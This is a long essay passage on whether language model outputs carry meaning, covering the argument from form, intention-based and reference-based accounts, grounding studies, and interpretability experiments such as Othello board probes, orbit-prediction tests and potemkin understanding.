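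The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They used it for systems that combine pieces of language from their training text according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other dangers of larger models, such as their energy use, the prejudices in that text, and people's readiness to find meaning in fluent language. The phrase is a memorable label for the conclusion of the argument from form but adds no further support for it. It is also misleading if it suggests that models mostly repeat stored passages, since nobody could store replies to more than a tiny fraction of possible conversations.

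An older tradition in linguistics took almost the opposite view of form. The distributional hypothesis of Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, gives an example from a table of word vectors that a program computed from word counts. The words closest to "queen" in the table include "princess", "king" and "crown", though the program had no information about queens except which words appear near "queen". The essay attributes the false statements that models make to the same method. It argues that even their true statements are true by accident, because nothing in the design connects words to things.

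People wrote most sentences about the capital of France because they knew what it was, so a model trained on those sentences depends indirectly on the facts. It is therefore too strong to say that the model gets the capital right "by accident". A model that names the right capital for nearly every country is no luckier than a schoolchild who learnt the capitals from a book. The essay itself says that false statements have become less common as developers train models on human feedback.

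### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill answer the argument from form by arguing that a word's meaning comes largely from the role of the associated concept, including its relations to other concepts, and doesn't have to be a link to things. Logical words are the clearest cases. Someone means *and* by "and" if she is prepared to infer "It is cold and it is raining" from the two separate statements, and either statement from the combination. This doesn't require pointing at anything, and a model can learn the pattern of inference from text.

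Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that the pattern fits too many things. An AND-gate, a simple electronic component, outputs a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. That matches the pattern for "and", but the gate is not about truth or anything else. If we let the low voltage stand for "true", the same gate computes "or", since its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

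They extend the point to whole languages by imagining a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. They argue that a model trained on this community's text would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so its parameters cannot depend on what the words mean.

This assumes that the two communities would write the same text, which they usually would not. If people used "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and changed nothing else, they would write that dogs purr and cats fetch sticks. To keep the text the same, we would also have to reinterpret "purr", "fetch", "stick" and thousands of other words so that all the changes cancelled out. Philosophers have shown that such reinterpretations always exist, but they are so contrived that no community would speak that way. So the relations between words greatly narrow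 down what the words could refer to, but don't settle it completely. Whether that is enough for meaning depends on how much of meaning is reference.

Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which covers relations between words and sentences, from referential semantics, which covers such things as truth conditions and the situations in which a word is appropriate. He thinks that language models have inferential semantics and that a machine with a camera and other sensors could also learn referential semantics. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he relies on evidence that the vectors in a model are arranged in nearly the same way as the vectors for other languages and as perceptual and physical spaces. For instance, if the vectors for colour words are arranged as the colours themselves are, connecting a few of the words to their colours might be enough to match the rest.

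Landgrebe and Smith complain that Søgaard has merely renamed syntax, and they also argue against his distinction between inferential and referential semantics. They say that in people, the relations between words result from talking about reality, so inferential semantics depends on referential semantics. This is plausible, but it helps Søgaard's case. If the relations between words in human writing result from people's dealings with reality, they contain information about reality, and a model that learns them acquires some of that information.

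Landgrebe and Smith also call inference "an exclusively human capability", although in the same reply they mention theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions from axioms. They presumably mean that only humans grasp why a conclusion follows. That may be right, but it is what they and Søgaard disagree about, so they cannot use it as a premise.

### How probabilities could reveal that two cats include a cat

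One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that, under certain assumptions about writers, such relations can show up in the probabilities of the texts they write.

In their simplest case, a third of all writers have no cat, a third have one and a third have two. The writers know three sentences: "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Each writer picks a true sentence at random, then picks again and may repeat it. "I have a cat" counts as true for someone who has two. The table shows how likely each kind of writer is to produce each of four possible texts.

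| Writer | "Two cats", then "a cat" | "Two cats" twice | "A cat", then "two cats" | "A cat" twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has one cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Has two cats | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average over all writers | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

After "I have two cats", a writer is as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat herself, because anyone in a position to say the first is also in a position to say the second. After "I have a cat", adding "I have two cats" is five times less likely than repetition, because many people who have a cat don't have two. In general, for writers like these, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

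*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

A model that had learnt the probabilities in the bottom row would therefore contain the information that two cats include a cat and not the reverse, though it was trained only on sentences.

Real people don't choose truths at random. They try to be informative and to save effort, as Grice pointed out, so they would hardly ever say "I have two cats. I have a cat." For writers who balance information against effort, Merrill and colleagues proved that *x* entails *y* exactly when

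*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. The left side compares adding *y* after *x* with stopping, and the right side compares repeating *y* with stopping. The two sides are equal if *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. Suppose both ratios are 1/1,000 when *x* is "I have two cats" and *y* is "I have a cat". The sides match, so *x* entails *y*. Now swap the sentences. "I have two cats" is news to someone who has just heard "I have a cat", so the left side might be 1/50, while the right side is still about 1/1,000. The sides differ by a factor of 20, so there is no entailment.

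The proof needs a model that has learnt the probabilities perfectly, and no real model has. Counting sentences in a corpus can't replace such a model because it would take too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to work for four-word sentences, which is about the size of the training data for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but in 2022 Merrill and colleagues doubted that the estimates would be good enough.

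Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and it generally worked better with models that predicted text better. In theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but on these collections the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than others. Only some special cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or", mostly followed the theory.

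The problem seems to be the assumption that writers always avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entail and found them at rates from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. A writer who always avoided redundancy would produce them less than once in 10,000 sentences. People repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. So the models' probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the proof does not explain how it gets there.

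These results refute the idea that text contains no information about meaning. They do not refute Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between a sentence and a speaker's purpose, because entailment is a relation between sentences. They also do not show that text determines what words refer to. The calculation would give the same result if "cat" meant dog throughout and as many people had dogs as cats. Someone who thinks that meaning consists in relations of inference can say that an ideal model would have learnt it, while everyone else will say that the model would have learnt only part of it.

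### What models know about flowers

If text leaves something out, it is likely to be what people know through their bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) tested this with about 4,442 words. In earlier research, 829 people had rated words on qualities such as how exciting, pleasant and easy to imagine they are. In addition, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses and with five parts of the body. For "flower", the questions included how much one experiences it by smelling and with actions of the torso.

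Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions, asked each for ratings four times, and compared the results with the human ratings. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learnt only from text, whereas GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learnt from images. Because people disagree about such ratings, it is fair to test whether a model agrees with individual people as well as they agree with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which there was no evidence that a model did worse than people by this measure.

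| Model | Training data | Feeling, size, imageability and the like (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Text-only models therefore did fairly well at judging whether flowers are pleasant but clearly worse at judging what it is like to smell or handle them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. This suggests that training on images helped, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in size and in other ways their developers have not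 disclosed.

The gap does not show that the missing knowledge cannot be put into words. Xu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that people seldom describe the movements involved in everyday things, so models have little text to learn them from. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later study found that further training on some of the human ratings can substantially improve a model's ratings. Since ratings are only numbers attached to words, a model can evidently learn some of the missing knowledge without a body.

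All four models are old by now. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". They asked the models to list whatever came to mind for each word, as psychologists had asked people to do, and sorted the answers into categories. People named more feelings and inner states, while the models gave more words that merely go together with the given one. The researchers then measured how closely the models matched people in the categories they used for each word. The correlation never exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better.

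The original participants in that experiment were German and the models saw translations, but a second experiment gave a similar result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage because the human figures are correlations between the averages of two groups. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so a single person would also fall short of those figures.

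When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, touch and so on, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. So the models have learned much of what people associate with a word, but they don't bring up these associations the way people do. A sceptic can say that a person's sense of "justice" comes partly from having been treated unfairly, whereas a model only has information about unfair treatment. This difference in how the two arrive at their answers is real, but it affects performance only on tasks where nobody prompts the model to use what it has learned.

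*Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that informed people disagree about how much of human meaning depends on the senses, so a lack of grounding does not automatically disqualify language models as models of the mind. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note that people acquire concepts both through the senses and from language alone.

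### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller assumed that the model learns only from form. They gave the example of a model trained on all the Java programs on a public website, without any record of what the programs do when they run. They said that such a model might learn to write correct-looking Java, but that nobody could expect it to work out a program's output.

Developers have since started to train models by running the code they write and rewarding them when it passes tests. If the meaning of a program is what it makes a computer do, a model trained this way has learnt from meaning as well as form. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers adds less, because the checker usually just compares the model's answer with a stored one. Most statements about things in the world, such as otters, have no automatic checker.

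Many current models also learn from images. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "large language model" broadly enough to include systems that process pictures and commands to tools. A photograph of an otter contains information about how otters look that the word "otter" does not, so the premise is false of a model trained on captioned photographs. There is some evidence that images affect what models learn. *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that models trained on language and images formed concepts of objects resembling those of people.

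Searle would object that the pictures reach the model as more numbers, with nothing to show that they come from a camera. But the argument from form concerned what information the training data contain, and light also reaches the retina without a label identifying its source. Harnad's better objection is that grounding requires the ability to interact with things, not just to look at pictures of them.

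Tools meet this demand for some words. An agent, as van Duijn and colleagues define it, acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adjust its actions. Most agents built on language models act on computers. When such an agent opens, renames or deletes a file, its connection to files is about as direct as a computer user's, so the word "file" is as well grounded for the agent as for the user. The word "cat" is less well grounded for the agent, which has at best seen pictures of cats. The argument from form therefore no longer applies to models as a whole. Whether it applies to a given word depends on what a particular model's training connected that word to.

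### Why words might need an intention

Suppose that a model has all the information it could need. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still say that its outputs mean nothing:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have such intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

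Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she is talking about that. Her statement would be true if the obvious interpretation decided what she said, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call it false. They conclude that her intention decides what she said. Other sentences also depend on the speaker's intention. When Sita says that Malik is quite tall, she is right if she means for a five-year-old and wrong if she means for a human being.

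They then extend the argument to unambiguous words. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and any set of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions select one meaning, but they differ from place to place. The word "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, while in Canada it means footwear, so a speaker must also intend to follow one set of conventions. She cannot mean whatever she likes, because she must have reason to expect her audience to understand her. These intentions can be implicit, so even a child who has never heard of conventions can have them.

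The examples show that intentions can override context, but it is less clear that they show there is no meaning without intentions. A departure board at a railway station may show that the 9.15 to Oxford is late without anyone having had that particular sentence in mind, because a computer assembled it from a timetable and a signal from the track. If the train leaves on time, passengers are right to complain that the announcement is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could correctly reply that the engineers intended the board's sentences as English. But the developers of language models also intend the models' outputs as English, so if such a general intention is enough for the board, it is enough for the models. A model may, however, lack the board's reliable connection between a particular sentence and a particular train.

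Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the second premise with several claims about how the models work. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which it means. But the vector is the same only at the start of processing, and attention then adjusts it to the context.

They also say that a transformer cannot detect whether its numbers encode language, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But nerve cells in the eye and the ear send similar signals to each other's, and what those signals represent depends on their causes and effects. Finally, they say that models only learn to predict tokens, so any beliefs or intentions they had would be about tokens. This is inaccurate for the later stages of training, which reward models for useful replies or working programs rather than for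 predicting the next token in a dataset.

Their claim about randomness is more interesting. Language models usually pick each token partly by chance. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. A model asked the same question twice may contradict itself. That is good evidence that it has no settled belief on that question, but not that it lacks one on questions where its answers agree however often one asks.

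Landgrebe and Smith also rely on intentions in their reply to Søgaard. They argue that people speak and interpret because they want something, but that a sentence loses its direct connection to the speaker's purpose once it is recorded. The text keeps "only a trace of these intentions" in how its words are connected, and training can capture only this trace. In their view, a human reader can recover the meaning by interpreting the text, but a machine cannot.

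But a human reader also has only the trace. Someone who finds letters from a great-grandmother she never met can often tell what the woman wanted, because she knows a great deal about people and their circumstances. The trace is therefore enough for a reader with the right background. It is a further question whether a machine could acquire enough of that background, and here Landgrebe and Smith fall back on their claim that nobody can model the human mind mathematically.

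### Reference through a community, through training or through the model's own aims

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about. For example, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her maths teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved the result. Yet she has said something false about Peano, so she must have referred to him. She could do this because she picked up the name from people who use it to refer to him. Language models pick up names from the same people, and their inputs are, in Mandelkern and Linzen's words, "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

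Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he no longer refers to the emperor when he uses it. A speaker who borrows a reference must intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since few people could describe it. They see no clear argument that models lack it.

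The aardvark case shows that an intention to do something else can break the chain, but not that the chain needs a separate intention to hold it together, since Lucy hardly seems to form one. A model that has no other use for "Peano" is in this respect more like Lucy than like the aardvark's owner. The reply works less well for "bat", which has two meanings in the community, so something has to determine which one applies. If the conversation is about caves, the context can determine this. If the conversation leaves both meanings open, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that nothing determines which one applies, but that would make some outputs ambiguous rather than all of them meaningless.

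Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever leave out intentions and say that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. On this account, if the most famous boxer of that name dominates the training data, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to basing reference on training data alone. But people use context to work out who a shared name refers to, and an account that included the current conversation could handle shared names the same way.

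Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose that training can give a model's internal states the function of representing things. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why hearts were passed on. Similarly, a state inside a model would represent something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training preserved the state for that reason. Mollo and Millière think that models can solve the "vector grounding problem", a phrase Hattiangadi and Schoubye take from them.

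This proposal requires neither a community nor an intention, and it allows for mistakes, since a state can fail to do what it is for, as a heart can. But it is hard to say what training selected for. Training on plain text rewards correct predictions of text, so the resulting states may have only the function of tracking text. Mollo and Millière consider training on human ratings more promising, because raters can reward an answer for being true. But raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so the states might have the function of tracking raters' opinions. Rewarding a model when its code passes tests avoids this problem, because the reward depends on what the program does.

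Models may also have intentions of a kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a fairly low standard for them. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs if units inside her correspond to things and vary systematically with the properties of those things. Her implicit intentions are connections from these internal representations to what she says. This standard doesn't require consciousness or a body. If researchers found such units in a language model and showed that they determine its output, the model would come close to meeting the standard, and the second premise would be hard to defend. The premise therefore depends on evidence from inside the models, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye mostly describe how models process and learn tokens instead.

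The models' behaviour also suggests that they may intend what they say. In the Turing tests, models told to seem human kept this up through unscripted conversations and adapted to what the interrogators wrote. The goal came from the prompt, but people who follow instructions can also intend what they say. A trained tendency can look the same from outside, so only evidence about what produced the replies could settle whether the models intended them.

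### Meaning without understanding, performance without meaning

A language model's outputs could have meaning without the model understanding them. A photocopy of a book is as meaningful as the original, and the photocopier understands neither. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that the outputs of language models have derived meaning in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for photocopies, because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the text it copies. They deny it for language models, because the outputs depend on statistical properties of text and not on whether anyone can understand it. If they are right, the analogy fails, but it is still possible to pass on a meaning without fully understanding it. Suppose Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Her report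 has the meaning the first speaker gave it. So Mandelkern and Linzen could be right about reference and the absence claim could still be true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that a language model's outputs are not meaningful, say they seem so because readers pretend that they are. An ant might by chance leave a trail in the sand that looks like an English sentence, and anyone who saw it would automatically read it as one. They call the meaning that readers supply in this way "ersatz meaning" and say it can be useful. When a model outputs "A bat is a mammal that can fly", the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that interpretation is the most likely to teach her something.

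The comparison with the ant does not explain why language models are useful. Nobody could learn zoology by asking ants questions, because even if one trail happened to spell out an answer, the next would be gibberish. If people reliably form true beliefs by pretending that a model speaks English, the model's reliability cannot be due to chance, though whatever explains it may fall short of meaning.

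Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that meaning comes from readers, but he does not call it a pretence. In his view, words acquire meaning through the way people take them up, assess them and hold one another responsible for them. A model's outputs are part of this practice, but the model is not a participant because nobody can hold it responsible for them. He stresses that this is due to the model's position, not a lack of ability, so a more capable model would be in the same situation. He leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in a position to be held responsible.

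On Fenoglio's view, then, a machine could equal people at every task without meaning anything by its words. The argument from intention has the same consequence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the models' usefulness unquestionable, and their premises don't imply that a system without intentions must give worse answers. To show that it must, they would have to add that some tasks require intentions, as Landgrebe and Smith do when they say that a speaker can heal a quarrel only by really wanting to.

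If the argument from form is sound, it limits performance, because a system cannot use information it cannot get. The size of the limit depends on the task. Text-only models were bad at judging which parts of the body people use with everyday objects, and a model that advised a physiotherapist or steered a robot would perform worse as a result. For most written work the loss is probably small, and images, tools and further training can reduce it. For example, a model can give a visitor directions to New York University without knowing how a subway seat feels. If it tells her to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, she will arrive whether or not the sentence meant anything before she read it.

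## Evidence from inside the models and from their errors

A model that tells a visitor to take the F train to West 4th Street may have learnt something like a map of the subway, or only which phrases usually answer which questions about trains. Either is enough to get her there when every station is open. If a station closes, a model with a map can work out another route, but one with only stored phrases will probably repeat the old directions unless it has a phrase for that particular closure.

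A system that uses an internal model differs from one that imitates surface patterns in three ways. It has an internal structure that corresponds to the state of its subject matter, it relies on that structure to produce its output, and the structure carries over to new cases, including tasks that were not part of its training. Researchers examine a network's activity to look for such a structure and for signs that the network uses it. They give the network new tasks and study its mistakes to find out how far the structure carries over.

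### Reading a network's activity and changing it

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from those numbers. Researchers record the activations for many inputs for which they already know the fact, train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

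Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler trained in 2024 to tell true statements from false ones. Using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, the probe was right 94% of the time. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model that gives a wrong answer has sometimes already determined the right one. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because the probe may respond to something that merely tends to accompany truth, and the rest of the network may not use the information the probe detects.

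Researchers can test directly whether a network uses the information a probe finds by intervening on its activations. They alter the activations until the probe indicates a different fact, let the network continue from there, and compare its output with what would be correct if the altered fact were true. If the output changes to match, the network was using the information. Other changes don't show this, because a large artificial disturbance could simply break the network.

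### A network that keeps track of an Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a small transformer that had learnt to continue games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so working out the state of the board from a list of moves requires following the game through.

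Li and colleagues trained the network only on such lists, taken from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to, and nothing in the input indicated the rules, the board, or even which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin on the square C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar games.

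They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate a probe reached in any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

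Probes beat 47% even on the untrained network, because some information about the moves survives almost any processing. The result to explain is the drop from 25.4% to 1.7% with training.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues adjusted a layer's activations *x* in small steps,

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from a board on which one square has a different state, and α sets the size of the steps. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, because the network tended to restore the original disc. Finally, they compared the network's preferred moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 positions, it made 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. For another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach,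 the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have learnt separate responses to those boards, since they never occur in games, so it was evidently working out the legal moves from its record of the squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found linear representations of the board in the same network, although earlier linear probes had produced poor results. They looked for whether the disc on a square belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so this distinction is more useful for its task. A probe can therefore fail because researchers have trained it to find the wrong property, even when the network's record of the board has a simple form.

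In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained on Othello games. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and finding very similar features across the models. Søgaard's account of meaning depends on results like these, which suggest that a system can recover the layout of a domain from the relations between its symbols. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so the results leave open whether a language model keeps track of cities or otters in a comparable way.

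### From Dallas to Austin

Language models are harder to examine because few of their individual units have a clear function. Keller and Eisenmann report that when researchers had GPT-4 describe what each neuron in GPT-2 responds to, the descriptions fitted more than 1,000 neurons well but failed for the vast majority. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked instead with features. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the active features feed into one another and into the output.

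In one prompt, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that Dallas is in. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and these lead to the answer, Austin. The model could also have reached "Austin" through a direct association with Dallas, since the two names often occur together. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, as expected if the model goes through the state.

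A machine of limited size needs to reuse what it stores, and the same link from Texas to Austin would also work for Houston and El Paso. In another of Anthropic's examples, a model writing rhyming verse picked out possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one of them. So a program that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens away.

Making the graphs takes a lot of manual work because people have to label and group the features. Some features are hard to interpret, and the method works only for some kinds of prompt. The examples therefore show that a language model sometimes goes through intermediate steps, but not how often.

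### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws of gravity

An internal model can also cover less of a subject than good performance suggests. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, accurately enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also accounts for tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

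Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer makes the same advance. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of that from assuming the planet had not moved.

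Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learnt Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. They trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 others. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass of a light planet, so they also supplied two force values from each test system, from which a network that had learnt the law could have calculated the rest.

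To find out what rule the network was following, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. None was Newton's, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance at all. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).

As a check, the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression then recovered the correct law for all five samples, so the task was feasible for a system with the right description of each case.

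They also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law appears in many texts of the kind these models learnt from. However, the prompt called the values "outcomes" and did not mention forces. The models may have failed to recognise what the numbers were, rather than recognising the law and failing to apply it.

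Like KataGo's losses, the orbit study supports Landgrebe and Smith's warning about unfamiliar cases but not their explanation, because a planet orbiting a star is a standard example of a system that equations describe.

### How much of a subject a network learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training nothing indicated that neighbouring intervals were close together. The network never fully learned this. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from its token vectors only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86.

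Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to teach the networks to correct small errors. What the networks learnt depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The pattern reversed when the networks could use only two positions, with *R*² about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The networks that used more positions predicted orbits more accurately, even though they represented the force less exactly.

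The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. A planet that no force acted on would simply repeat its last step, and the force adds a small correction:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*².

Here *r*(*t*) is the planet's position at time *t*, Δ*t* is the time between observations, and *a*(*t*) is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that receives only *r*(*t*) and *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) has to compute something close to *a*(*t*) to predict well. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same mass and used probes but no interventions, so it remains open whether their network would pass the force tests that the earlier one failed.

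Kepler clearly understood something about the planets. A network that represents their ellipses likewise has an internal model of their orbits, though not of gravity. Whether it understands planetary motion depends on whether "understanding" means having a model of the orbits or of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, then took networks already trained to predict legal moves and trained them further on 100 labelled examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels when the boards differ. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71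 and 0.84. The transformer trained on Othello was particularly likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves.

This is consistent with the intervention experiments, which tested legal moves, as the network had learnt to predict those. Practice did help when the new task was to judge which player had more discs. The practised transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without practice.

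A network seems to learn about as much of its subject as its training task rewards. To predict legal moves, it needs only the facts about the board that affect which moves are legal, and to predict orbits, it needs only ellipses. Human writing also contains explanations of planetary motion and calculations based on them, so a model that had learnt only ellipses would predict such texts badly. The orbit study is a good reason not to infer from accurate predictions that a model has learnt a theory, but it doesn't measure what language models have learnt.

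### Right definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. In the view of Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, no person would misunderstand rhyme in this way. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

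They argue that an exam can test whether a student understands haikus without covering every possible haiku, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and also write wrong haikus. An interpretation of a concept sorts all possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with the correct interpretation on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with the correct one on a keystone but differs from it elsewhere. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing an exam designed for people is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student.

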